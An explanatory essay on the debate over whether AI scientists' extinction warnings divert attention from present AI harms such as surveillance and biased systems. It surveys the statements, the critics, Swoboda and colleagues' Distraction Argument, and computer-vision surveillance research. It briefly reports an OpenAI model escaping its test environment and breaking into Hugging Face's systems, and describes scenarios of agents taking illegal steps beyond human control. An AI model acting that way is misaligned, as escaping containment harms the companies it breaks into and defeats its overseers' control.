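# The critique that academics' warnings of AI extinction divert attention from present harms

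## What did AI scientists sign, and what did the statements ask for?

Since 2023, hundreds of AI researchers, including several founders of the field, have signed public statements warning that AI could cause human extinction. Other researchers raise the diversion critique, which holds that these warnings draw attention, money and political effort away from harm AI already does, some of which the signatories' own field helps to produce. Some critics add that signing doesn't require researchers to change what they do, since a professor can sign a warning and go back to the same research the next day. How fair these objections are depends partly on the statements, which range from a single sentence with no addressee to a page of demands on companies and regulators.

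An existential risk, or x-risk, is a risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses its future. In arguments about AI the term mostly means extinction, and x-risk advocates are people who argue publicly that this risk should be a priority. Their usual example is loss of control, which the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) explains roughly as follows. People give a goal to an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own instead of only answering questions. The agent takes dangerous or illegal steps to reach the goal. If agents are by then good enough at hacking, or hold enough power over infrastructure, people may be unable to stop them.

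Present harms are the damage AI systems already do through discrimination, surveillance, exploited data work, deception and use in war. For example, a man suffers a present harm when police arrest him because face recognition software wrongly matched his photograph to a suspect's, and his case file is evidence of that harm. The argument for extinction risk relies on reasoning about what later systems will be able to do, along with any early signs in today's systems.

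### The pause letter, March 2023

The first big statement was the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, dated 22 March 2023 and usually called the pause letter. The institute is a non-profit that campaigns on extreme risks from technology. The letter called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Its main text does not include the word "extinction".

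The letter justified the pause with four questions. Two were whether to let machines fill the news and social media with propaganda and falsehood, and whether to give them every job, even the ones people find satisfying. People who study present harms also worry about both of these. The other two questions were about nonhuman minds that might eventually replace us, and about losing control of our civilization.

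The letter contained many fairly concrete requests. Its signatories asked labs to make the pause public and verifiable, and to use the time to write shared safety protocols with independent experts, who would also audit the protocols. They asked governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not pause quickly. They also wanted new regulators, tracking of large computing facilities, watermarks to distinguish real content from synthetic, auditing and certification, legal liability for harm caused by AI, and public funding for technical safety research. A liability law or an auditing system would help the wrongly arrested man as well as people afraid of extinction, though the letter did not make that argument.

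Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatories to the letter on 29 March, including Elon Musk, the Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak and the heads of two smaller AI companies, Stability AI and Conjecture. The Future of Life Institute has since recorded 31,810. A signature is only a rough guide to what the signer thinks. On 31 March, the Future of Life Institute (2023) acknowledged that not all signatories agreed with the letter completely, and that people had added false names after the text leaked early. It said it had since improved its checks.

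### One sentence, May 2023

Two months later, on 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a San Francisco non-profit, published the statement that most people mean when they talk about scientists warning of extinction. Its signatories endorsed a single sentence, which holds that reducing the danger of extinction from AI "should be a global priority", on a level with pandemics, nuclear war and other threats to whole societies.

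Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto and Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal head the list of signatories to the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*. Both have won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, and they were then the two most cited computer scientists. More than 100 professors of AI also signed, as did the chief executives of the three leading AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The Center for AI Safety noted in its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) that Meta's leaders had not signed.

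The sentence is addressed to no one and proposes no law, so a signatory could favour a treaty, a research budget or very little action. CAIS kept it short on purpose. Its preamble explained that people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that the statement should open up discussion and create common knowledge among experts of how many of them took these risks seriously. By that standard, signatories need do nothing more than sign, and the statement succeeds if enough well-known people do.

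The statement ranked extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, but not against discrimination or surveillance by AI, the comparison that matters most to critics. In the press release, CAIS did call it crucial to address the negative impacts that people around the world already feel, and its director, Dan Hendrycks, named malicious use, misinformation and disempowerment as immediate risks. But the professors had signed only the one-sentence statement, which, unlike the press release, was short enough for a headline.

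### From a priority to a prohibition

Some of the same scientists were more specific in "Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress", a paper published in *Science* in May 2024. In the announcement from the University of Oxford (2024), Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, described the paper as a call for strict government regulation instead of voluntary codes written by industry.

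The Future of Life Institute released the Statement on Superintelligence on 22 October 2025. Its signatories went further, calling for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports it. The institute defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks (Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*).

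Hinton, Bengio and Russell signed again, this time alongside Steve Bannon, Susan Rice and Prince Harry. AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) reported more than 700 signatories on the first day, and the Future of Life Institute now lists 134,015. The institute says early signatories included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta.

The statement does not specify who would impose the prohibition, though in practice it would have to be governments. Russell said the proposal is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" and only requires adequate safety measures. That is a mild reading of a text that calls for a "prohibition", but he has a point, because the prohibition would end once the two conditions were met. Its severity depends on how hard they are to meet, and the statement leaves open who would decide that.

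Not every appeal of the period concentrated on extinction. eWeek's *200 Experts Demand Global AI Red Lines by 2026* describes a call for international limits. Its signatories warned of disinformation, mass unemployment, manipulation of children and human rights violations, as well as engineered pandemics.

### The statements of 2026

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*. They worried that AI might soon automate AI research, after which capabilities could grow faster than anyone can understand or control. This is an industry statement, but industry and academia overlap. Dawn Song, for example, is listed as a Berkeley professor on the CAIS statement and as a vice president at Meta on this one.

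The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for deliberately slowing AI progress. As Shivam points out in *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress*, they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The statement's reason for going to government first is that each company and country is under competitive pressure not to slow down alone. A single firm that stopped might only lose its place to a rival. The same reasoning would excuse an individual researcher for not stopping, since a researcher is easier to replace than a firm.

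Two academic statements followed in the autumn. On 16 September, days after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning, 42 mathematicians wrote to Paul Nurse, president of the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences. All were fellows or foreign members of the society. Their *Open Letter to Paul Nurse* expressed "extreme concern about the pace of development of AI" and declared that none of them had any significant involvement with AI companies. The declaration addresses a suspicion that Green (2026) described in *Open letter from Fellows of the Royal Society on AI existential risk*. Green wrote that people often ask whether the whole alarm is hype from AI companies, and that mathematicians can see independently that it is not. Terence Tao, who published Green's post on his blog, supported the letter but could not sign because he had collaborated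 with the industry.

OpenAI's AI had just solved the Navier-Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, and the mathematicians judged that the best systems now matched top human mathematicians in many areas. They thought it highly likely that the same systems were about as strong in cybersecurity, the control of autonomous weapons and the development of biological and chemical agents. They are experts on how well AI does mathematics, but their claim about these other fields is an extrapolation that a mathematician has no special standing to make. Times Higher Education's *Royal Society urged to declare AI 'emergency'* reports their modest request that the Society tell government and the media that this is an emergency. Almost 200 researchers had signed by the time of that report.

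On 13 October, about 400 scientists from 34 countries, again including Hinton and Bengio, published a letter about containment, the barriers that keep an AI model inside its test environment. BetaKit's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator* (2026) reports that, over the preceding summer, an OpenAI model had escaped its test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and that other companies had disclosed similar incidents. The scientists proposed an international body to set containment standards and keep a register of failures, which it would eventually make public. According to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*, they also wanted developers to keep frontier models disconnected from outside networks at first, under independent oversight.

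This letter doesn't fit neatly into a debate about present versus future harms. A break-in at a real company is a present harm, but people who warn of extinction also see it as an early, small case of the loss of control that could one day be fatal. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign. CNA reports that he thinks the incidents reflect engineering failures more than any existential danger.

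### What the signatories asked of themselves

| Statement | Governments | Companies | Signatories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Moratorium if labs do not pause; regulators, audits, liability | Six-month pause above GPT-4; shared safety protocols | No pledge; a general wish to "refocus" research |
| CAIS statement, May 2023 | No specific request | No specific request | No pledge |
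| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | A prohibition, by implication | An end to work on superintelligence, by implication | No pledge |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | US support for tools to slow the field | No specific request | No pledge |
| Letter to Paul Nurse, September 2026 | A warning, through the Royal Society | None reported | None reported; signers declare no significant company ties |
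| Containment letter, October 2026 | International body and incident register | High-assurance containment at once | None reported |

None of the first four texts commits signatories to change their own research, and press accounts of the last two mention no such commitment. The closest is the pause letter's statement that "AI research and development should be refocused" on making existing systems more accurate, safe, interpretable and so on. This applies to academics, since they do AI research, but the letter does not specify who should do the refocusing, and no signatory promised to do it. The pause would have affected very few professors, because hardly any university group could have trained a model larger than GPT-4 in 2023.

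The mathematicians' letter to Nurse is a partial exception because it took the signers' own conduct into account. Tao was kept off the list because he had worked closely with the industry. But the condition covered only past ties and did not restrict what anyone did afterwards.

Academics can write guidance for their own profession. In June 2026 a working group of mathematicians released the Leiden Declaration on AI in mathematical research, which Mint's *OpenAI vs Mathematicians* describes as a set of recommendations for mathematicians, institutions and policymakers, endorsed by the International Mathematical Union. The declaration deals with AI-written proofs, a far smaller matter than extinction, and recommendations are weaker than pledges, but its drafters included their own profession among those who had to act. The absence of a pledge in the AI scientists' statements proves little about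 any one signatory's conduct, since a signatory may have changed course without announcing it.

### AI ethics and AI safety

The dispute over these statements is roughly between two research communities. People in AI ethics mostly study present harms, and ask who loses when an algorithm screens job applicants, who labels the training data and for what pay, and what companies do with personal information. The ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency is one of their main meeting places. People in AI safety mostly study severe future risks. They ask whether very capable systems will do what their makers intend, whether someone could use them to build weapons, and whether people could still switch them off.

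Many people work on both present harms and extinction risk. Laura Weidinger was the lead author of a 2021 survey of the ethical and social risks of language models, and in 2026 she signed *Pacing the Frontier*. Marian Rogers Croak signed the CAIS statement while running Google's centre for responsible AI. David Krueger, who heads a non-profit on societal-scale AI risks, told the Los Angeles Times that people already let AI decide whom to kill in war. He gave this as an example of a general handover of power to machines, but it is also an example of a present harm.

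Organisations have also brought together concerns about AI's present harms and its future risks. In October 2023 the Future of Life Institute and the youth group Encode Justice published a joint letter on both present harms and emerging threats. After the British government's AI Safety Summit that autumn, four UK academies, including the Royal Society, asked for work on both the immediate effects of AI on lives and livelihoods and the longer-term concerns about existential risk, in the Academy of Medical Sciences' *A joint statement on the AI Safety Summit*. Backers of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) include the American Federation of Teachers and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, as well as Pause AI and ControlAI, which campaign on extinction risk.

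The pause letter's list of supporting research includes both Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a founding text of AI safety, and "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues that is among the best-known works in AI ethics. Bender, Gebru and their co-authors published a statement against the letter within days.

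## What does the diversion critique claim?

The objection was more than six years old when Bender, Gebru and their co-authors raised it against the pause letter. Crawford and Calo (2016), in a comment for *Nature* called "There is a blind spot in AI research", argued that fears about AI's future were distracting researchers from the risks of systems already in use.

Kate Crawford and Ryan Calo had helped to organise four White House workshops on AI that year. They wrote that hospitals and courts were already using AI systems, but that there was no agreed way to measure their effects on people over time. They gave the example of a program that predicted which pneumonia patients would develop complications. It recommended sending asthma patients home, although asthma puts them at high risk. The hospital had always sent these patients straight to intensive care, so they rarely appeared in its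 records of people who needed further care. The program therefore classified them as low-risk.

Crawford and Calo partly blamed their own field, saying that AI researchers' enthusiasm had helped lead doctors, banks and employers to adopt AI. Even researchers who dismissed the idea of a superintelligent takeover supported putting relatively untested systems into important institutions. Crawford and Calo wanted funders to pay for much more research on how AI affects the people around it. They said that hypothetical scenarios, including the trolley problem applied to driverless cars, had dominated public debate, but they didn't measure this. They considered such thought experiments useful but limited. In 2016 the complaint was fairly mild and mostly about what researchers chose to study.

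### The critique in 2023

Gebru's Distributed AI Research Institute, or DAIR (2023), published an angrier reply to the pause letter on 31 March. Its authors agreed with some of the letter's requests, such as watermarks for synthetic media, which they had already proposed in "Stochastic Parrots". But they thought that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these requests, and that the letter addressed none of the harms AI was already causing: the exploitation of workers and theft of data, the spread of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands. This last criticism is too harsh, because the letter's signatories asked whether machines should fill the news with propaganda and called for legal liability. It is fairer about data workers, whom the letter left out.

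The authors had expected something like this from the Future of Life Institute, which they associated with longtermism, the view that the far future should weigh heavily in what people do now. But they were "dismayed to see the number of computing professionals" who had signed. They thought decisions about AI should not belong to unelected tech leaders or to academics who were enjoying an "AI summer" and depended largely on Silicon Valley for money. They wanted to hear from gig workers, artists whose work companies had taken, migrants who face automated border controls, and people traumatised by the job of filtering what chatbots produce.

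Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023) of the Oxford Internet Institute responded similarly to Hinton's public warnings that spring. They cautioned against "sci-fi" that is "dressed up as science" and wanted attention on today's problems. When the CAIS statement came out two weeks later, DAIR reissued its reply to the pause letter. In Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same*, the DAIR engineer Dylan Baker called the new statement self-serving hype that distracts the public and regulators from concrete harms. Hendrycks, the director of CAIS, answered that it would be reckless either to prioritise only present harms or to ignore them.

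The critique got its most prominent platform in June, when *Nature* published an editorial headed "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The editors compared talk of extinction to a magician's sleight of hand and wrote that the image of an all-powerful machine "encourages investment and weakens arguments for regulating the industry". Price (2024) quotes this passage in *Big bang, low bar* in order to attack it. According to Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, the editors' two main complaints were that doomsday talk feeds a race between nations to build AI and that it lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion.

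Huw Price, a Cambridge philosopher, thought the editorial was close to reckless. He argued that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it, and that the editors could not have had the expertise to put the probability of extinction that low. His argument is a good reply to someone who thinks the warnings are baseless, but it doesn't settle whether they divert attention from present harms, because a well-founded warning could do that too.

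### The return in autumn 2026

Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 revived the critique. Within days, Marcus (2026) argued in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* that a decade of talk about doom had made the leading AI companies richer and more powerful, because investors gave them billions more after every warning. Sara Hooker, a former Google researcher who co-founded the AI company Adaption, asked in NDTV's *Extinction Not A Credible Risk* why people were so focused on one future event instead of the evidence. She also objected that talk of slowing down lets a few large companies set the pace for everyone else.

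Baker had called the 2023 warnings self-serving, but by 2026 some prominent critics accepted that the people giving them were sincere. Marcus defended Coxon against personal attacks. In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, Ball (2026) believed that Coxon had left because he was truly worried. This concession does little to weaken the critique, since a sincere warning can divert attention as effectively as a cynical one.

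The critique's targets had also changed. Crawford and Calo wrote about researchers, and the DAIR authors were dismayed by computing professionals. In Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), Gebru named Musk, Altman and Amodei, and accused them of marketing their systems as superintelligent when they should be discussing faulty and unreliable products. Marcus and Ball were mainly answering Coxon, who had worked at two AI companies. Some of what they say about the industry's interests doesn't apply to a professor with no company ties, or to the mathematicians who wrote to Nurse.

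The plainest version of the critique appeared in November in Mills's *AI doomsday hype is "stealing all the attention" from immediate threats* (2026), an Axios interview with the Wharton professor Ethan Mollick. Mollick said that of course people should worry about the apocalypse, but he feared they would be unable to talk about anything else when AI was about to affect jobs and was already damaging schools. He also wanted more discussion of AI's benefits, such as tutoring and better health care, whereas Gebru would probably want the attention to go elsewhere.

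### Four claims that critics run together

Baker's remark to Popular Science accused the signatories of hype, self-interest and distraction in about two sentences. Most critics similarly run several accusations together, which makes their claims hard to test. They may mean that the warnings take attention from present harms, take money and researchers, relieve companies of accountability, or crowd out the people AI has harmed. Each of these claims could be true while the other three are false.

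*The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, an essay by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues in the magazine Noema, gives the fullest account of how warnings might divert attention from present harms. Three of the four writers are academics in Montreal, two of them at Bengio's university, and Blaise Agüera y Arcas is a vice president at Google. The essay starts from the fact that a government can pass only so many laws in a year, and an academic can think about only so many risks. People also take cues from one another about what deserves attention, so they tend to focus on the same risks. If enough eminent scientists call extinction a global priority, regulators and other researchers will turn towards it and spend less time on surveillance, disinformation and biased decisions, even if nobody intends this. Richards and colleagues believed that most of the scientists raising the alarm meant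 well and had not thought about the side effects.

They also claim that putting extinction first may hamper work on known harms, but that "the converse is not true". This asymmetry must come from a second claim, that work on present harms also protects people against extinction, while work on extinction does much less for present harms. Limited attention can't explain it, because an hour that a legislator spends on biased hiring software is also an hour not spent on extinction. Their examples are reasonable. Teaching people to resist manipulation by today's chatbots would also help against a manipulative superintelligence, whereas a ban on the open release of AI models, meant to prevent an uncontrollable system, could reduce transparency and help monopolies. But they admit that some research on extinction also has immediate uses, such as methods for detecting manipulative behaviour in AI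 systems.

The cue-taking could also work in the other direction. A frightening headline may interest people who had never thought about AI, and some of them will go on to read about facial recognition. Richards and colleagues partly concede this when they write that talk of rogue superintelligence draws policymakers to AI safety. And if attention is limited, the time spent on extinction might be taken from climate change or migration, which they also mention as a drawback. That loss would be serious, but present harms from AI would get as much attention as before.

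Money and researchers are scarce too, but extinction research takes money from work on AI's present harms only if both depend on the same budget. A science agency with a fixed sum for AI fits the claim well, but a rich donor who would otherwise have bought malaria nets doesn't. Marcus puts the funding of x-risk advocates at perhaps close to a billion dollars, or even more, but we can't tell from the amount alone where the money would otherwise have gone. Similarly, fairness research loses a doctoral student who picks AI safety instead, but not one who would otherwise have joined a bank.

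The accountability claim does not depend on attention being limited. Warnings of extinction could obscure responsibility through the language they use. The DAIR authors wrote that accountability lies "not with the artifacts but with their builders", and that people lose sight of this when they describe AI as a powerful mind. Ball applies the point to the OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face's systems in the summer of 2026. Many reports said the model had "gone rogue". The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, whom Ball cites, pointed out that the usual safeguards against hacking were off during the test, and that engineers had accidentally left the model a route to the internet. She attributes the incident to OpenAI's poor security.

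It is a good example, though not all the scientists who warn of extinction drew the conclusion that Ball fears. Those who signed October's letter on containment wanted an international body to set standards for developers.

Companies could also become less accountable under the law. Gebru told Democracy Now! that executives lobby for self-regulation to avoid liability under existing laws, and she called the result regulatory capture, meaning rules that serve the companies they should restrain. David Thorstad, whose blog post Swoboda and colleagues summarise, thinks that companies use talk of existential risk to look responsible and so escape pressure over the harm they do now. Gebru or Thorstad can be right only if somebody with power over the companies actually eases off, whatever executives hope.

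The last claim is that the debate about AI gives too much weight to industry leaders and too little to the people AI harms. University of Washington's *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today* presents a paper by academic ethicists who object that industry leaders and "spotlight-seeking luminaries" are monopolising the global conversation about AI. In *Beyond the robot apocalypse*, the same ethicists, Jecker, Atuire and colleagues (2024), want to work with people whom AI has left behind and bring forward the voices of communities it harms. Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, adds that journalists assume the people who make the technology must know best, and quotes Bender's complaint about "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle".

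A hearing has only a few witnesses and a news programme has one or two guests. If organisers want people who can talk about superintelligence, they will probably invite people who build AI, which leaves fewer places for others. This could happen even while attention to present harms is rising. For example, a parliamentary committee might spend a whole day on discrimination by algorithms and hear only from executives.

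Meredith Whittaker's version is more of a moral complaint. In *Meredith Whittaker on AI doomerism*, she argues that AI already puts low-wage workers, Black people, women and disabled people at risk, and that waiting for a threat that includes the most privileged person in the world implies that harm to everyone else doesn't matter until then. She objects to the order in which people start to care, so a count of newspaper articles couldn't prove her wrong.

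### The Distraction Argument in premises

Swoboda and colleagues noticed that critics had made their case mostly in newspapers, blogs and interviews, and that hardly anyone had set it out carefully enough to evaluate. They call it the Distraction Argument and reconstruct it roughly as follows.

1. Talk of existential risk from AI has four effects. It increases hype and investment. It leads technology executives to dominate public discussion of AI policy while they argue for self-regulation. It leads AI companies to frame public discussion around future risks. And it leads politicians to focus their bills on AI that may exist later.
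2. If it has these effects, it distracts from addressing the real harms that AI causes today.
3. Therefore, it distracts from addressing those harms.

The conclusion follows from the two premises, so the authors examine the premises. For each of the four effects, they ask whether it is happening, whether talk of extinction causes it, and whether the effect would distract from present harms if it did.

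They accept that investment has soared, with funding for generative AI rising nearly eightfold in a year to $25.2 billion. But they find no evidence that fear of extinction was the cause, and think it simpler to suppose that ChatGPT brought in the money and that the money then made people more afraid. Executives have a lot of influence over AI policy, but so did tobacco and energy executives, who usually played risks down. In response to the claim that companies steer conversation towards the future, they point out that Google's chief executive called biased images from the company's Gemini model "unacceptable" and took the feature offline. They add that politicians have kept passing laws on current problems such as deepfakes.

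They also find the second premise weak. They write that attention is not always zero-sum, and that concern about extinction may lead people to think about other risks as well. They conclude that the claims behind the argument are "largely unsupported".

One of the seven authors, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised both the pause letter and the Statement on Superintelligence. Uuk discloses the affiliation, and readers can check the reasoning, but the institute has an interest in this verdict.

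Critics can make a stronger argument than the paper's reconstruction. A critic needs only one route from warnings to neglect, whereas the first premise asserts that four routes all hold, so it is false if any one of them fails. The premises also leave out limited attention, which is central to the Noema essay and to Mollick's complaint. It comes up only when the paper assesses the second premise. The paper does cite the Noema essay, but for a different argument, about the chances people would have to intervene before a superintelligence could hurt them. Also missing from the premises are the people AI has harmed and whether anyone hears from them.

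Some of the tests are also stricter than they need to be. Executives may have been powerful long before 2023 and still have found extinction a convenient subject. The paper also concedes that the four effects could lead to "some distraction", though not necessarily a significant amount. That comes close to granting the conclusion as the paper words it, which is only that talk of extinction distracts, with no amount specified.

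A better version of the critique would leave out hype and the motives of executives. It would start from three premises. First, people who make decisions about AI have limited time for it. Second, warnings of extinction lead them to spend more of that time on extinction. Third, the warnings don't lead them to spend enough additional time on AI to make up for the time lost on present harms. If all three are true, present harms get less time than they would have without the warnings. The first two are hard to deny, at least in the case of busy legislators. Nearly all the disagreement is about the third, which takes evidence to settle.

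Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023), in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, made a different argument that is in some ways stronger. Responding to the CAIS statement, they argued that a global priority should be urgent as well as important. They thought most signatories believed that runaway AI was some way off and would take a scientific advance nobody could anticipate. If so, they argued, society should start with the harms it can already reduce, and build institutions that will also be useful later. This argument is about what should come first, so it doesn't depend on showing that extinction warnings have diverted attention from present harms.

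But the argument depends on the danger being remote, and that premise has become harder to defend. In September 2026 the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Someone who believes that will think preventing extinction is urgent too. Lazar and colleagues could still reply that the estimate is wrong, or that present harms are easier to address, but they could no longer assume that x-risk advocates agree the danger is remote.

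### Share, level and the world without the warnings

The diversion critique claims that present harms would get more attention if academics did not warn of AI extinction. This is easily confused with two simpler claims, that present harms now get a smaller share of attention, or that they get less attention than before. Those two can also conflict, because the amount of attention to present harms can rise while their share falls.

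Suppose a country's attention to AI, measured in newspaper articles or hours of parliamentary debate, totals 100 units in a year, with 60 going to present harms. Scientists then publish their warnings about extinction, and the next year the total is 180, with 80 going to present harms. The share going to present harms has fallen from 60% to 44%, so a critic can say that extinction is taking over the conversation. But present harms also get a third more attention than before, so an x-risk advocate can say that nobody has lost anything.

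Neither has shown whether the warnings diverted attention, because AI was also spreading quickly that year and people would have talked about it more anyway. The table adds two guesses about what the year would have looked like without the warnings. In both, present harms keep their 60% share. All the figures are invented.

| | Total attention to AI | Attention to present harms | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
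| Year before the warnings | 100 | 60 | 60% |
| Year after the warnings | 180 | 80 | 44% |
| Same year without warnings, if interest grew slowly | 120 | 72 | 60% |
| Same year without warnings, if interest grew fast | 160 | 96 | 60% |

If interest in present harms would have grown slowly without the warnings, the warnings increased attention to those harms by 8 units, even though their share of attention fell. If interest would have grown fast, the warnings reduced that attention by 16 units, even though the total amount still rose. The critic and the advocate could agree about every newspaper article and still disagree about which of the last two rows is closer to the truth.

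This weakens some of the evidence that Swoboda and colleagues rely on. They report that attention to immediate concerns has not decreased and has sometimes grown. Because that finding is about the amount of attention, it counts against the view that the warnings have driven present harms off the agenda, but it doesn't rule out the last row. Critics instead describe shares of attention. Mollick says that extinction is "stealing all the attention", and Jecker and colleagues complain of a monopoly, but present harms may lose nothing by having a smaller share of a much bigger conversation.

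In Fakti's *AI Should Not Be Reduced to a National Security Issue*, Gebru argues that talk of geopolitical rivalry, as well as of future autonomous machines, pushes discrimination and opaque decisions into the background. If coverage of discrimination did fall, talk of competition with China might therefore be part of the cause. Experimenters can isolate the effect of extinction warnings on a small scale by showing a warning to some people and not to others, then asking both groups about present harms, but they can't do this with a whole country's newspapers.

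Whether the share or the total amount of attention given to present harms matters more depends on what people do with that attention. A man wrongly arrested because of face recognition needs a lawyer and perhaps a reporter. He is better off if more of them work on such cases, even if ten times as many people are writing about superintelligence. But a one-day summit has a fixed amount of time, so spending an hour on extinction reduces both the share and the amount left for other topics.

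## Which present harms does academic AI research contribute to?

A wrongful arrest based on a face recognition match can begin with academic research. Researchers publish methods for finding and comparing faces, and someone collects the photographs to train and test them on. A company then builds a product, a police force buys it, and an officer trusts the result. Critics who accuse AI scientists of neglecting the harms of their own field have cases like this in mind, and universities contribute to them in several ways.

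Academics publish methods and datasets for others to use, and a company can adopt a method without its inventor knowing. Researchers can also cause harm directly when they build datasets, by filming people without consent or underpaying the workers who label the footage. Universities also train students, and one who learns to write software that tracks pedestrians can take that skill to a carmaker or a police contractor. Companies and armed forces fund some research and so influence which problems academics choose. Publication also gives a method scientific legitimacy. If a respected conference accepts a paper on guessing people's ethnicity from photographs, buyers may assume that such software works and is acceptable to use.

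Researchers can count papers, patents and affiliations, so there is decent evidence on methods and ties to industry. It is much harder to find out what graduates go on to build, or whether anyone bought a system because of a conference's approval.

### From papers to surveillance patents

The best evidence comes from computer vision, the branch of AI that extracts information from images and video. In a 2025 *Nature* study, Pratyusha Ria Kalluri of Stanford, Abeba Birhane of Trinity College Dublin and their colleagues linked papers from CVPR, one of the field's main conferences, to the patents that cite them. They analysed more than 19,000 papers from 1990 to 2020 and more than 23,000 patents, according to the *Nature* press release in Scimex's *Big Brother IS watching you!* The number of papers contributing to surveillance-related patents rose fivefold between the 1990s and the 2010s. In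 a random subset of 100 papers and patents, 90% of the papers and 86% of the patents involved extracting data about humans. Their subjects included faces and other body parts, people shopping or gathering in groups, and homes, streets and offices.

According to Trinity College Dublin, the institutions that produced the most surveillance work were Microsoft and four universities: Carnegie Mellon, MIT, the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign and the Chinese University of Hong Kong. Birhane said the team found that surveillance was pervasive and normal in computer vision research, contrary to the usual view that only a small part of the field is harmful.

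The researchers also objected that papers often refer to people as "objects". The habit is partly innocent, since software can detect people in the same way it detects cars and cats, and the field calls the whole task object detection. But someone reading such a paper could easily miss that the main use of the research is to track people.

The figures are weaker evidence of harm than they first appear. A patent that cites a paper shows that someone thought the paper relevant, but the patent's owner may never have built the invention or used it to watch anyone. "Extracting data about humans" is also a very broad category, which includes detecting pedestrians so that a driverless car can avoid them and analysing how an injured patient walks. So the 90% is not the proportion of research meant for spying, although Scimex claimed in its headline that "most computer-vision research is for spying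 on people". The fivefold rise is in the number of papers, and CVPR grew enormously over those decades, so the rise alone doesn't show how the share of such papers changed.

Even with these caveats, the study makes it hard for computer vision researchers to claim that surveillance is a rare or unforeseeable use of their work. Kalluri had a fellowship from Open Philanthropy, a large funder of research on extinction risk, which complicates the idea that two camps are competing for money.

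### A dataset its creators withdrew

DukeMTMC-ReID is a collection of images of people whom researchers at Duke University filmed on campus. Other researchers used it to work on re-identification, which means recognising the same person on different cameras. A shop could use re-identification to avoid counting customers twice, and a police force could use it to follow someone across a city.

The creators have since taken the dataset down. In its 2026 guidelines, CVPR cites it as an example of data "discredited by the creators" and tells authors not to use it in submissions. ECCV, a European computer vision conference, has the same rule. NeurIPS (2026), a leading machine learning conference, tells authors not to use any dataset that its creators have withdrawn, except to audit or criticise it.

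Taking down a dataset doesn't delete copies that have already been downloaded or change software already trained on it. That is presumably why conferences still name this one in their rules. They can reject a paper that uses it, but a surveillance company can use it without publishing.

Neither CVPR nor ECCV identifies anyone the data harmed. The people in the footage have the most direct complaint, because strangers could download and study their images. If a police force later tracked someone with software trained partly on those images, that person would struggle to prove it, because developers normally combine many datasets and methods. The researchers' part is much clearer, because they decided whom to film and what to release. They could also withdraw the files, though no one can withdraw a method once other people understand it.

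Conferences now also have rules about collecting such data. NeurIPS tells authors who create a dataset of real people to ask for explicit consent or explain why they couldn't. It also requires them to pay crowdworkers at least the local minimum hourly rate. These rules cover some of the harms that the DAIR authors accused the pause letter's signatories of ignoring, and researchers can follow them without predicting what a distant user will do.

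### What influential papers left out

Critics say that researchers contribute to these harms and also fail to discuss them. In *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2021) checked this in 100 highly cited papers from 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019, drawn from NeurIPS and ICML, another leading machine learning conference. They read each paper's abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion, and labelled more than 3,500 sentences according to what each presented as desirable.

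Performance came up in 96% of the papers, generalisation (working well on new data) in 89%, efficiency in 84% and novelty in 77%. Of the 100 papers, 68 didn't mention any need in society, and only 4 rigorously explained how the research would meet one. One paper discussed possible negative effects, another mentioned them, and the other 98 did neither.

Two people independently labelled 40% of the papers. They agreed only moderately about which values a paper expressed, but substantially about whether it discussed harm or social need, so the finding that few did is fairly secure. The papers were highly cited ones that other researchers built on, and may not have been typical. The bigger limitation is that the newest came out in 2019, the year before NeurIPS first required authors to write about the impact of their work. Critics therefore can't use the 98% figure to describe the field now.

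In *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields*, Jiang, August and colleagues (2025) extended the study to 226,600 abstracts from 2013 to 2022. They used word lists to detect ten values automatically, and found that computer vision researchers still emphasised performance, generalisability and novelty. This supports the earlier finding about what researchers advertise, but doesn't test the finding about harm, because abstracts have little room to discuss risks. Birhane and colleagues had also warned that automatic methods miss values that authors express subtly.

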